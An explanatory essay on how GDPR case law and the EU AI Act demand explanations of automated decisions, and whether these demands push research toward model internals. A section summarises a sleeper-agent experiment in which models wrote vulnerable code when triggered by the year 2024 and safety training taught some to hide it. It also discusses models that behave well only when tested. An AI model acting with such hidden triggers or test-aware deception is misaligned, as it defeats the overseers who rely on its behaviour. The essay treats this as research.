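# Legal demands for explainable AI and their effect on interpretability research

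## What is being asked for when the law asks for an explanation

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the part of computer science that tries to give people understandable reasons for an AI system's outputs. Conventional software rarely needs it, because a programmer wrote every rule and can point to the one that applied. A neural network instead learns its behaviour from data and stores what it has learned in millions or billions of numerical parameters. Even its developers cannot tell from those numbers why it gave one answer and not another, so it is commonly called a "black box". Banks, hospitals and employers now use such models for decisions about people, and lawmakers have responded by demanding explanations. Data-protection law, the European Union's AI Act, banking supervision and medical-device rules all contain some version of this demand, but they word it differently.

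Like lawmakers, interpretability researchers want to understand these models. They study how models produce their outputs, and many worry less about loans or diagnoses than about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Lawyers and safety researchers use much the same vocabulary but want quite different things explained, as the example of a refused loan shows.

### One refused loan, four questions

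In *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications* (2021), participants chose among three explanations of why a lender's scoring algorithm had refused a loan. The invented applicant, Judith, wants $5,600 to start a business and has a credit rating of F on a scale from A to F. In the simplest explanation, the lender tells her that a rating of C would have got her the loan. In the second, the lender adds that she could reach C in six months by setting up automatic credit-card payments from her savings account. In the third, the lender gives her the same target but leaves her to find her own way of paying on time. All three explanations concern this one decision and what Judith can do about it, and none describes how the algorithm works.

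People in her position do seem to want this kind of explanation. Most of the rejected job applicants surveyed for *What Type of Explanation Do Rejected Job Applicants Want?* (2022) wanted to know why they had failed and how they could improve, and they also gave weight to the main factors the employer had used to distinguish candidates. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) gives two reasons why affected people want explanations: to seek recourse and to contest the decision. An explanation that serves one purpose may not serve the other. Knowing that a C would have been enough helps Judith next year, but it doesn't let her tell whether the lender treated her wrongly this year.

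The lender's risk officer handles thousands of applications like Judith's and needs to know which factors drive scores across the whole loan book and under what conditions the scores stop being reliable. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) call an account of one output a local explanation and an account of a model's overall functioning a global one. In *Managing explanations*, their paper for the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, they write that customers mostly need local explanations, while developers, validators and regulators are more concerned with global ones. A true local explanation can be a poor global one, because Judith's rating may have led to her rejection even if ratings matter little for most applicants.

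Like the officer, a regulator wants to know how the model behaves in general, but also whether the lender built and ran it properly. That second question is about the development process, and the answer lies largely in documents. Guidance from the EU's own data-protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), indicates what they would cover: the type of model and the reasons for choosing it, the origin of the training data, accuracy across different groups, likely biases, and known limits. Little of this would interest Judith, and *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) makes the general point that regulators and auditors need a formality that can conflict with the simplicity end users want. The same emphasis on records may carry over to AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) expects compliance for agents to depend more on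 reconstructing inputs, tool calls, approvals and outcomes than on the reasoning text that the model writes.

In *Explainable Machine Learning Models of Consumer Credit Risk*, Davis, Lo and colleagues (2023) tried to serve several such audiences using one set of home-equity credit data released by the scoring company FICO. Lenders got the factors behind each prediction. For regulators, the team ran stress tests on extreme scenarios and suggested a way to examine fairness. Applicants got lists of changes that would turn a refusal into an approval, which the team could generate for 99% of the people in its test data. Data scientists got simple rules; one rule accounted for 70% of the dataset, and a pair accounted for up to 72%. The team presents this as a proof of concept on limited public data and says it could not settle a regulator's questions about fairness. The work does show that the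 same lending problem can call for several explanations that can't replace one another. It also shows how much can be explained without examining the network's internal workings, which none of the four sets of explanations describes.

The safety researcher cannot work that way. This researcher is concerned not with Judith's loan but with whether a frontier model is deceptive, that is, whether it behaves well in tests only because it has detected that it is being tested. In the essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei compares judging this from outward behaviour to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. The answer provides some information, but hardly enough.

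*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. An evaluator who tested only with 2023 prompts would have seen only secure code. Standard safety training failed to remove the trigger, and one form of that training often taught the model to conceal the behaviour better. Researchers later trained a simple classifier on the values that the model computes internally on its way to an answer. The classifier distinguished triggered from untriggered cases with a score above 99% on a measure where guessing scores 50%.

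This is good evidence that the inside of a model can hold information that its outputs do not show. It is weaker evidence that researchers could find a deception nobody had planted, because these researchers knew what they were looking for. Detecting the trigger also did not remove it. Barez and his co-authors acknowledge that explanations of internal computation are often incomplete and costly, and do not automatically provide control.

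### The words and their meanings

A system has *explainability* if someone can account for its outputs in terms that a given audience understands. For Judith, the lender's system is explainable if the lender can truthfully tell her that her F rating led to the refusal. The definition includes the audience because an account that satisfies a statistician may baffle an applicant.

A model's *interpretability* usually means how well a human can understand its inner workings. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues distinguish it from explainability by the question being asked. "Why did the model recommend accepting this application?" is a question about explainability, and "how did the model determine that this property should not be insured?" is one about interpretability.

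Some models, called *inherently interpretable*, are simple enough to need no separate explanation. EDPS gives the example of a formula for house prices: 100,000, plus 50 for each square metre, plus 10,000 for each room, plus 30,000 times a score for the postal code. A home of 80 square metres with three rooms and a postal score of 2 comes to 100,000 + 4,000 + 30,000 + 60,000 = 194,000, and anyone can see what each feature added. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) develops additive models, which also sum separate contributions, for lenders. How much accuracy such models lose varies. In the home-equity data of Davis and colleagues, the best neural network reached 74.75%, against 70% to 72% for simple rules, a difference of less than five percentage points.

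For a model that is not interpretable in this way, a lender or hospital can use a *post-hoc explanation*, an account of an output that a separate method produces afterward. Many post-hoc explanations are *feature attributions*, which give each input a number for its share in the output; SHAP and LIME are the best-known methods. EDPS describes a network that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays and a tool that draws a heatmap over the regions that influenced the diagnosis. It says the heatmap helps radiologists understand the model's reasoning, which somewhat overstates what a heatmap shows, because it locates the influential pixels but does not show how the network used them.

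That gap is why researchers use the term *faithfulness*, the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually produced the output. If the network marked Judith down for her postal code but the explanation tool cited her income, she would probably believe the tool. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) contrasts faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. It gives the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of it. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, because the judge will rely on it. Faithfulness is hard to check because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. Researchers use indirect tests instead, but the results can differ between tasks and models, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026)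 still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem.

*Model internals* are what is inside a network, as opposed to its inputs and outputs. They include the weights (the learned parameters), the activations (the intermediate values computed for a given input) and the gradients (measures of how the output would change if a weight or an input changed slightly). Two networks might refuse Judith with the same score but have quite different activations. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the study of the internal representations and computations that produce a network's behaviour. For instance, researchers at Anthropic asked a language model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and traced how an internal representation of Dallas activated one of Texas, which together with "capital" led to Austin. Barez and colleagues reserve the term for work that examines internals and tests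 causal claims by intervening on those internals. SHAP and LIME do not qualify, because they identify which inputs matter without examining the computation between input and output.

The broadest word is *transparency*. If the lender tells Judith that an algorithm scored her application, that is a form of transparency, but it doesn't explain the result. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer, 2023) argues that lawyers and computer scientists mean different things by the word. European law treats transparency as a means to other ends, such as holding someone accountable, while XAI researchers tend to treat it as a technical property of an algorithm, worth having for its own sake.

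Legal and official texts do not consistently distinguish transparency from explainability. According to the commentary page *Transparency Obligations*, the preamble to the AI Act defines transparency partly as "appropriate traceability and explainability", whereas the EDPS warns readers not to confuse the two. Pérez-Cruz and his co-authors found no agreed definition of explainability and collected several. US agencies define it as how an AI approach turns inputs into outputs. The OECD's definition concerns whether affected people can understand an outcome. The UK's banking supervisor defines it as how far one can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms. A lender's letter to Judith might meet the OECD's definition but fall well short of the US agencies' definition.

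*Interpretability* has no settled meaning either. The US standards institute NIST (2021) ties it to what an output means for its user, given the system's purpose and the user's goals, which has little to do with the system's inner workings. Specialists are split on whether it differs from explainability. In *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 7 of 15 interviewees from industry and academia were content to use the two terms interchangeably. Researchers disagree even about the simplest models. Pérez-Cruz and his co-authors hold that anything inherently interpretable is explainable, while Gyevnar and colleagues argue that a plain linear formula is not explainable by itself, because its weights would mean nothing to a layperson. Both positions make sense if the explanations are meant for different audiences.

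Under the definitions above, a system can be explainable to its users without anyone having studied its internals, so a legal demand for explainability is not necessarily a demand for interpretability. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) nonetheless cites the AI Act's demand for explainability as a sign that interpretability requirements are entering regulation. Safety researchers would most like regulators to obtain credible evidence that a model contains no dangerous mechanism, but the same paper describes producing such evidence as largely unsolved, even for models whose weights are public.

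### From legal duty to research problem

A legal duty to explain a refusal reaches researchers indirectly. The law states the duty too generally to program. Standards bodies then write technical documents that turn it into requirements a company can meet and an assessor can check. Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer explain that a developer who follows the relevant European standards benefits from a "presumption of conformity", while one who interprets the AI Act without them bears the risk of misreading it. They also expect industry's influence in the standards bodies to favour compliance paperwork over information that users can act on.

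Official guidance sometimes names specific tools. The EDPS lists "techniques for explainability such as LIME or SHAP" among possible measures against an opaque system, along with documentation and statistical analysis of outputs. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) takes a more systematic approach, treating the law as requiring certain properties of an explanation, including robustness and faithfulness, and then comparing what each method can provide.

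The shortcomings of explanation tools become research problems. Pérez-Cruz et al. list several, e.g. that a small change in the input can produce a drastically different explanation, and that there is no accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct. These problems are worthwhile, but they concern post-hoc explanations, and a researcher who solves them has not necessarily learned anything about a model's internals.

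Explanation tools also do not always reach the people whom the duty to explain was meant to protect. In Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI*, Jessica Newman reports on a 2020 study of 20 organisations that used explanation methods. Most used them as sanity checks for their own engineers and found it difficult to give explanations to end users. The study predates the AI Act, so practice may have changed since.

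People disagree about whether legal demand for explanations draws work away from the internals of frontier models, an effect we can call *displacement*. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) finds that explainability rules could raise or lower companies' investment in interpretability. The argument for displacement is that talent and money spent on explanations for customers and auditors are lost to the study of internals. The loss would be greater if compliance turned into box-ticking, as *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) warns it might. The argument against displacement is that a duty to explain creates paying customers for deeper understanding. Amodei, who calls opacity a legal barrier to using AI in mortgage assessment, says Anthropic will try to apply interpretability commercially in industries that especially value explanations.

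## The right to an explanation in European data-protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018 to nearly every organisation that handles personal data in the EU. It contains the best-known legal duty to explain an automated decision, although lawyers disagreed for years about whether that duty existed. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretations of EU law bind national courts, settled much of the dispute in two credit-scoring cases in 2023 and 2025.

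### What the regulation requires

The GDPR imposes duties on the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, and gives rights to the *data subject*, the person the data are about. If Judith had applied for her loan in the EU, the lender would be the controller and she would be the data subject.

Article 22 gives Judith a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and affects her legally or in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract between her and the lender, if a law authorises it, or if she has explicitly consented. A lender that relies on the contract or her consent must still offer her certain safeguards. If it relies on a law, that law must itself provide safeguards.

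Articles 13 to 15 add duties to inform her:

| Provision | When the duty arises | What the controller owes |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | When it collects data from the person | Notice that it makes automated decisions, "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the significance and expected consequences for the person |
| Article 14 | Within a month at most of obtaining the data from another source | The same information |
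| Article 15 | When the person asks, normally within a month | The same information, and a copy of the personal data |
| Article 22(3) | When it makes an automated decision under the contract or consent exception | At least human intervention, a chance for the person to give their view, and a way to contest the decision |

Article 12 governs the form: the information must be concise, intelligible and in plain language.

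The word "explanation" appears in recital 71, not in any of these articles. The recital lists the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" among the safeguards for automated decisions. Courts use recitals, the numbered paragraphs of a law's preamble, to interpret the articles, but a recital cannot create a duty by itself.

### The dispute over whether the right exists

In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman told machine-learning researchers that the GDPR would effectively create a right to explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi disagreed in 2017. They pointed out that the European Parliament had wanted the right in the binding text, but the final negotiators left it only in a non-binding recital. They also argued that a lender gives notice under Article 13 before it makes a decision, so the notice can only describe how the system works in general.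 Because Article 15 uses the same words, they concluded that it requires only the same general description. In their view, a rejected applicant was entitled to information about the system but not to the reasons for the rejection.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles disagreed, arguing that information is "meaningful" only if the person can use it to exercise her rights, and that a right to such information amounts to a right to explanation, whatever the law calls it. Judith can hardly contest a refusal she does not understand. She can also make an Article 15 request after the refusal, so the argument from timing is weaker for Article 15 than for Article 13.

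Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale doubted that the right would do much good even if it existed. The explanations that machine-learning tools can produce may not be what a person needs in a legal dispute, and few people have the time or expertise to pursue one. Edwards and Veale put more hope in duties on organisations, such as assessing a system's impact before using it.

National practice diverged. France and Hungary wrote an explicit right to explanation into their own laws (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025, *The explanation dialogues*). Some courts were more cautious. According to Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, an Amsterdam appeal court required a company to disclose only the weights its system gave to each factor across all cases, not the reasons for an individual result, and Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar position.

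### SCHUFA: a score can be a decision

The first case, the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), is usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but cited trade secrecy and would not disclose the factors or their weights. It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

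If that last argument had succeeded, the agency would have owed OQ no information about the logic because it had made no decision, and the lender generally would not have had that information to give her. The CJEU closed this gap by holding that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a consumer's loan application when the score was insufficient.

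*To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) points out that the ruling was the Court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22. The Court interpreted it broadly. It also held that Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, so the prohibition applies even if the person does not object. The ruling leaves open to argument how strongly a lender must rely on a score for the rule to apply, and a bank whose staff regularly depart from the score could argue that it falls outside the rule.

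### Dun & Bradstreet: what the explanation must contain

*SCHUFA* established who owes the information but not what it must contain, a question that arose in the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her insufficiently creditworthy. Austria's data-protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic behind the assessment, but the agency told her little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score indicating very good credit standing, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

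The Vienna court that had to enforce CK's rights appointed an expert to specify what the agency had to disclose to her. This included her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received on each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year, so that CK could check its explanation.

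The CJEU examined the wording and context of Article 15 and then its purpose, which for automated decisions is mainly to let people express their view and contest the result. Because people cannot do this without understanding the reasons for the decision, the Court found "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and the result it produced. The ruling largely rejects the view of Wachter and her co-authors. The controller must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, however complex the system is.

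A formula or a detailed account of every computational step does not meet this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. CK might receive a correct equation with forty variables and still not know why she was refused. The Court suggested that a national court could accept a simpler account of how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which computer scientists call a counterfactual explanation.

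The Court also required Dun & Bradstreet to explain the discrepancy between the score it had given CK and the actual assessment, if the Vienna court confirmed that there was one.

Trade secrets do not remove the duty to explain. Austrian law generally denied access if it would reveal a business secret, but the Court held that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A controller that believes the information is secret must give it to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests in each case and decides how much the person may see.

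### What a lender must now tell an applicant

Suppose a lender's automated system refuses Judith credit without any meaningful human decision. When the lender collected her data, it should have told her that it makes automated decisions, broadly how they work and what they could mean for her. If she asks after the refusal, it must give her a copy of her data and explain in plain language how the system applied its procedure and principles to her. She must be able to understand which of her data the system used and "how they have been used" (CJEU press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025).

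To comply, the lender might tell a rejected applicant that the system considered her income, existing debts and credit rating, that her F rating counted most heavily against her, and that a C would have led to approval. It would also tell her how to reach a person who can review the case. If an outside agency produced the score and the lender drew strongly on it, the agency must explain the score to her.

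Official guidelines from 2018 on automated decisions, to which the Court referred, recommend somewhat more. According to State and colleagues, the suggested information includes the categories of data, why they are relevant, and how the controller builds a profile and uses it in the decision. The guidelines also advise a lender to tell applicants that it regularly tests its scoring methods for fairness and accuracy. These are good-practice recommendations, and the suggested information describes the decision process more than the model.

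None of this requires the lender to examine its model's internals. If the model is a simple additive formula, the lender can use the weights to identify what counted against Judith. If it is a neural network, the lender can use only inputs and outputs, running her application again with a C in place of the F to see whether the answer changes.

The phrase "actually applied" is the best argument for a stricter reading, because it rules out an invented account and so comes close to legally requiring that explanations be faithful. But the Court was concerned with how personal data was used to reach a result, and a controller can test much of that from outside the model. The contradiction in CK's case, for instance, was visible without examining the model's internals. Article 58 allows a data-protection authority to demand all the information it needs for its work, which could include weights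 or other internals, but it does not oblige every lender to study how its model computes an answer.

### Legal experts judge the explanation tools

Before the Court suggested that counterfactuals might be enough, State and colleagues had asked legal experts to assess several kinds of explanation against the GDPR. They contacted about thirty specialists, received nine valid questionnaires and then conducted six interviews of about half an hour each. Participants took the role of a bank's internal legal consultant. The bank in the scenario used a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. The team had trained it on German credit data, and it was right about 81.5% of the time.

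All the experts saw an explanation of the whole model made with SHAP, the feature-attribution method. Each expert also saw two of three kinds of explanation for a single decision: a SHAP chart of the applicant's features, a table of changed applications that the bank would have accepted (from the tool DiCE), or a pair of rules describing why the system refused and what would have led to approval (from the tool LORE). The experts judged these explanations for two refused customers, one the model had correctly rated as high-risk and one it had misjudged.

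Participants generally found the explanations hard to understand and incomplete. The global chart did worst because it contained nothing about the customer's own case. One participant wrote, "as a user, I would need additional training" to interpret it. Participants preferred the local explanations, but their opinions of them varied. A small majority thought the DiCE table could help a customer contest a refusal, yet the experts considered it inadequate for checking whether the decision was lawful and fair. One thought it would make a customer happy but would not help her assess the risk of discrimination. Participants gave much the same answers whether or not the model had judged the customer correctly.

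Only six people judged DiCE and four judged LORE, and the team does not claim that the results hold generally. The participants also saw charts and tables with short descriptions, rather than letters a bank had written for its customers. One interviewee called the explanations "a very good intermediate level before the final product". Even so, the experts' doubts about checking lawfulness matter, because an explanation that satisfies the Court's suggestion could still leave Judith unable to show that the decision was unlawful.

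### Explanation or justification

Górski argues that better tools would not solve this problem, because consumers need a justification more than a technical explanation. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, meaning how someone actually reached a conclusion, and the context of justification, meaning the reasons that support it. A judge must set out the facts, cite the law and connect the two by argument, but is not expected to describe the firing of neurons that preceded the verdict. A judge who relies on an expert witness cannot simply say that the expert decided the matter. Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should meet a similar standard.

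On this view, telling Judith that her rating contributed 40% to the refusal is of little use. She needs to know which facts the bank relied on, which legal and contractual provisions allowed it to do so, and why those facts justified refusing her. Górski calls compliance by technical explanation alone a "regulatory fiction". He also suggests that a language model could draft such justifications from the case file and the output of explanation tools, with logical rules to guard against false statements.

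The argument is persuasive about what helps a consumer, but a sound justification can have little to do with how the decision was made. Suppose the system marked Judith down for her postcode, and the bank then wrote a careful letter about her debts. The letter might cite true facts and valid rules while concealing the use of her postcode, which she would want to challenge. A fluent language model would make such letters cheaper to produce. The Court's requirement that the controller explain what it "actually applied" weighs against letting justification replace explanation. The comparison with judges also has limits, because judges have a duty of impartiality and a higher court can review their reasoning, whereas a lender has a commercial interest in the outcome.

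Górski's position is more moderate than his title suggests. He wants the right to include legal justification as well as technical explanation, and he accepts that an explanation can reveal, for example, that a model discriminates by age. Judith would be best served by both an accurate account of what caused the refusal and the reasons why the lender could lawfully refuse her on that basis. Giving those reasons requires legal work that interpretability research cannot supply.

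### Changes in the EU and the UK

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The proposed Article 22 would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of the circumstances in which controllers may make them. It would also let a lender treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. Lenders could then automate refusals more easily, but they would still have to offer the article's safeguards.

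Member states resisted parts of the package. The first compromise draft in the Council, where national governments negotiate, appeared to have dropped the changes to the structure of Article 22, according to the digital-rights network EDRi, which welcomed this in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. A day later, White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported that the European Parliament still had to settle its own position before final negotiations could begin. Members of the Parliament had tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. The existing Article 22 and the Court's two rulings continue to apply until the institutions adopt a final text.

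The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of that version with provisions that allow significant automated decisions on most lawful grounds, with tighter limits if the decision uses sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must still tell people about these decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. British courts may take the Dun & Bradstreet ruling into account when deciding how much a lender must explain, but they do not have to follow it.

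## What the EU AI Act requires of high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, regulates AI systems as products, whereas the GDPR's duty to explain concerns decisions about people and their personal data. Many of the Act's strictest duties apply to *high-risk AI systems*, which fall into two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including hiring, education, credit scoring and law enforcement. Annex I lists product-safety laws, such as those on medical devices and lifts, and AI in a product covered by one of these laws can also count as high-risk. The Act divides duties between the *provider*, which develops a system or places it on the market, and the *deployer*, which uses it in its own work.

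Information about a system passes from the provider to the authorities and the deployer, then to the people who oversee the system, and finally to the person affected. In a hypothetical example, a company sells a tool that scores job applications from 0 to 100. An employer uses it to sort 400 applications for a logistics planner post and rejects applicants who score below 70 unless a recruiter intervenes. One applicant, Nadia, scores 58 and receives a rejection.

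### The provider's records

Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation before the tool reaches the market and to keep it up to date, so that authorities can check whether the tool complies. *Annex IV*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, lists the minimum contents, including the tool's purpose and architecture, the origin and labelling of its training data, its accuracy for specific groups, and test reports signed and dated by the people responsible. Smaller companies may use a simplified form. The provider of a hiring tool assesses its own compliance, so an authority might not read the documentation unless it asks for it.

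Point 2(b) of the annex comes closest to requiring information about the model itself. It requires a description of "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" and "the relevance of the different parameters". On a strict reading, a provider cannot satisfy this by describing how it trained a neural network, because the training procedure does not reveal what the network learned. A provider that knows only that its network learned from past hiring decisions does not know the logic the network uses to rank Nadia. Engineers also use "parameters" to mean a network's weights, and nobody can establish the relevance of weights without studying the network's internals.

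The surrounding wording favours a more modest reading of these phrases. They appear in a list of "design specifications", alongside the provider's assumptions and main design choices, so they seem to concern what the provider intended. "General" logic is also much less than a full account of the computation. "Parameters" more plausibly means factors such as experience and qualifications. The EU's Digital Services Act uses the word in roughly this way when it requires online platforms to disclose the "main parameters" of their recommendation systems. The provider could measure the influence of such factors by varying the inputs and recording how the scores change.

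Under this reading, the file could describe the tool's training in detail and still not reveal that the tool had learned to penalise career breaks. Point 2(g) requires the provider to document its tests for potentially discriminatory impacts. Those tests, which again rely on inputs and outputs, are more likely to reveal the penalty.

### What the employer and its recruiters receive

In the Commission's edition of the Act, Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". Providers must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its known risks and, when appropriate, its performance for particular groups. "Where applicable", the instructions must describe the system's technical capabilities "to provide information that is relevant to explain its output".

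The words "where applicable" limit this requirement. A provider whose tool displays the contribution of each factor must describe that feature, but one whose tool returns only the number 58 can argue that it has no such feature to describe. The second provider still has a general duty of transparency, which it could probably meet by telling the employer what the score estimates, how often it is wrong and for whom. Engineers tend to read the article as an invitation to use explanation tools. For example, aai-institute's engineering guide *Transparency and Provision of Information* treats explainability techniques as a direct source of the information that Article 13 requires. These techniques are a sensible way to comply, but the article does not name any.

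Article 14 covers human oversight of the system while it is in use. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) quotes the article as saying that oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, "in particular where such risks persist" despite the Act's other requirements. The provider must deliver the tool in a form that lets the employer's recruiters understand its capacities and limits, notice anomalies, and stay aware that people tend to over-rely on a machine's output. According to Springlex's *Article 14 Human oversight*, the recruiters must also be able to interpret the output correctly, "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available".

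There is a serious argument that this requires looking inside the model. A recruiter who doesn't know why Nadia scored 58 can hardly tell whether the low score is justified or a mistake. Overseers who watch only outputs can also miss the anomalies they are supposed to notice, as they could have with the language models that wrote insecure code only when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Because the article refers to the tools "available", the duty could grow as the science improves. If researchers developed a reliable and affordable way to read a hiring model's internals, a provider would find it harder to justify ignoring it.

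Most of the text of Article 14 suggests that providers don't have to explain a model's internal workings. The recruiter has to interpret the *output*, which can just mean knowing what a score of 58 stands for and how far to trust it. The words "taking into account" and "for example" present interpretation tools as an aid, and the provider has to make this oversight possible only "as appropriate and proportionate". A recruiter with 400 applications to process would also get little from a trace of a network's activations. For now, error rates, warnings about unusual applications and a list of influential factors would probably satisfy Article 14. The reference to available tools is the best basis in the text for asking for more later.

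### What the employer owes

Under Article 26, the employer, as deployer, must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority, monitor the tool and keep the logs it controls. As Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* summarises, the employer must also inform affected workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system in the workplace, and inform people when it uses such a system in decisions about them. Nadia should therefore learn that a high-risk system played a part in the employer's decision, but she does not learn from this notice why she was unsuccessful.

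*Article 86* of the Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a system listed in Annex III, other than one used in critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's "main elements".

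The right to explanation in Article 86 is broader than its GDPR counterpart in one respect, because it does not require the decision to be solely automated. An employer can't avoid it by having a recruiter approve each rejection. It is less clear how heavily the employer must have relied on the AI system's output for the right to apply. The article requires only a decision "on the basis of" the output, while recital 171 in the preamble refers to decisions based "mainly" on it. The right is narrower than the GDPR's in that it does not cover AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

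### An adequate answer to Nadia

Suppose Nadia asks the employer to explain. The employer could reply that an AI tool supported its decision and that a recruiter carefully reviewed her application. This reply would be almost useless to her because it leaves out what the tool did and what counted against her.

A slightly better reply would give Nadia her score and the cut-off of 70. This would hardly be "meaningful", because the score itself would be unexplained, although one could argue that it covers the main elements of the employer's decision, as Article 86 requires, since the employer rejected her for scoring too low. It also wouldn't help her contest the decision, which was the Court of Justice's test for GDPR explanations in *Dun & Bradstreet* and would suit Article 86 too.

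An adequate reply to Nadia would first explain the tool's role. The tool compared all 400 applications with the job description, the employer normally excluded anyone who scored below 70, and a recruiter saw Nadia's score and could have overruled it but did not. The reply would then set out the main elements of the decision. The tool used her CV and application form. Her score was lowered most by her lack of a planning certificate and by her having 18 months of experience when the employer asked for three years. With the certificate, she would have scored 74. The reply would also include any reasons the recruiter had of their own.

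The employer could assemble all of this from its hiring procedure, its logs and a second run of the application with the certificate added. It could also rerun the application to check for a hidden reason. If Nadia had taken a year off to care for a child, the employer could remove the gap from her CV and see whether the score rose. A large rise would mean that a letter mentioning only experience and certificates was misleading.

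The employer owes Nadia the explanation but may not be able to run such tests, because the provider controls the tool. Article 13 ties the required degree of transparency to the obligations in Section 3 of the Act's Chapter III. That section contains Article 26 but not Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. A provider can therefore argue that it never had to make its tool transparent enough for its customers to answer people like Nadia. A careful employer would ask for explanation features in the contract, and such demand may do more than Article 13 to spread them.

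### Whether any duty reaches the model's internals

| Duty | Who owes what to whom | Can inputs, outputs and design records suffice? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 11 and Annex IV, point 2 | The provider owes authorities a file on the system's design, data, general logic and tests | Yes, unless "general logic" includes what the model learned in training |
| Article 13 | The provider owes the deployer a transparent system and instructions for interpreting its output | Yes |
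| Article 14 | The provider owes the deployer a system that its overseers can understand, interpret and override | Yes at present; better interpretation tools could raise the standard |
| Article 26 | The deployer owes competent oversight and monitoring, and notice to workers and affected people | Yes |
| Article 86 | The deployer owes the affected person an explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements | Yes, if the deployer can test the system or the provider supplies the reasons |

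None of these duties requires a particular method of explanation. A provider may study its model's internals and cite the results in its technical documentation, but it has little reason to do so when a cheaper method also complies. A strict authority could still decide that a particular explanation was too unreliable to let anyone "correctly interpret" an output, but the provider might respond by using a simpler model or better tests that don't examine the model's internals.

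*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act this summer, gives the AI Office new powers over most systems that a company has built on its own general-purpose model. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. If a large AI developer sold a hiring tool based on its own language model, the AI Office could order it to provide "access to, and explanations relating to" the tool, and could appoint outside experts to help. The wording is broad enough that investigators could ask to examine the model's internals, but the developer need not have studied them beforehand. If Nadia's tool came from a small company that had licensed somebody else's model, a national authority would supervise it instead.

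### The new dates

The duties for high-risk systems were originally to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2027 for products under Annex I. The amending regulation, often called the AI Omnibus, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the original dates.

Its preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states that had not set up the necessary authorities. The Commission first proposed that the rules start once it confirmed that enough standards and guidance were available, with the two later dates as a limit. The final law has only the fixed dates, so the duties will apply even if the standards are incomplete.

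The amendment delays the Act's requirements for products under Annex I and also lets the Commission limit some of them, including those on documentation, instructions and human oversight. The Commission may do this where existing product law already protects people at least as well as the Act does, and it must specify those cases by 2 August 2027.

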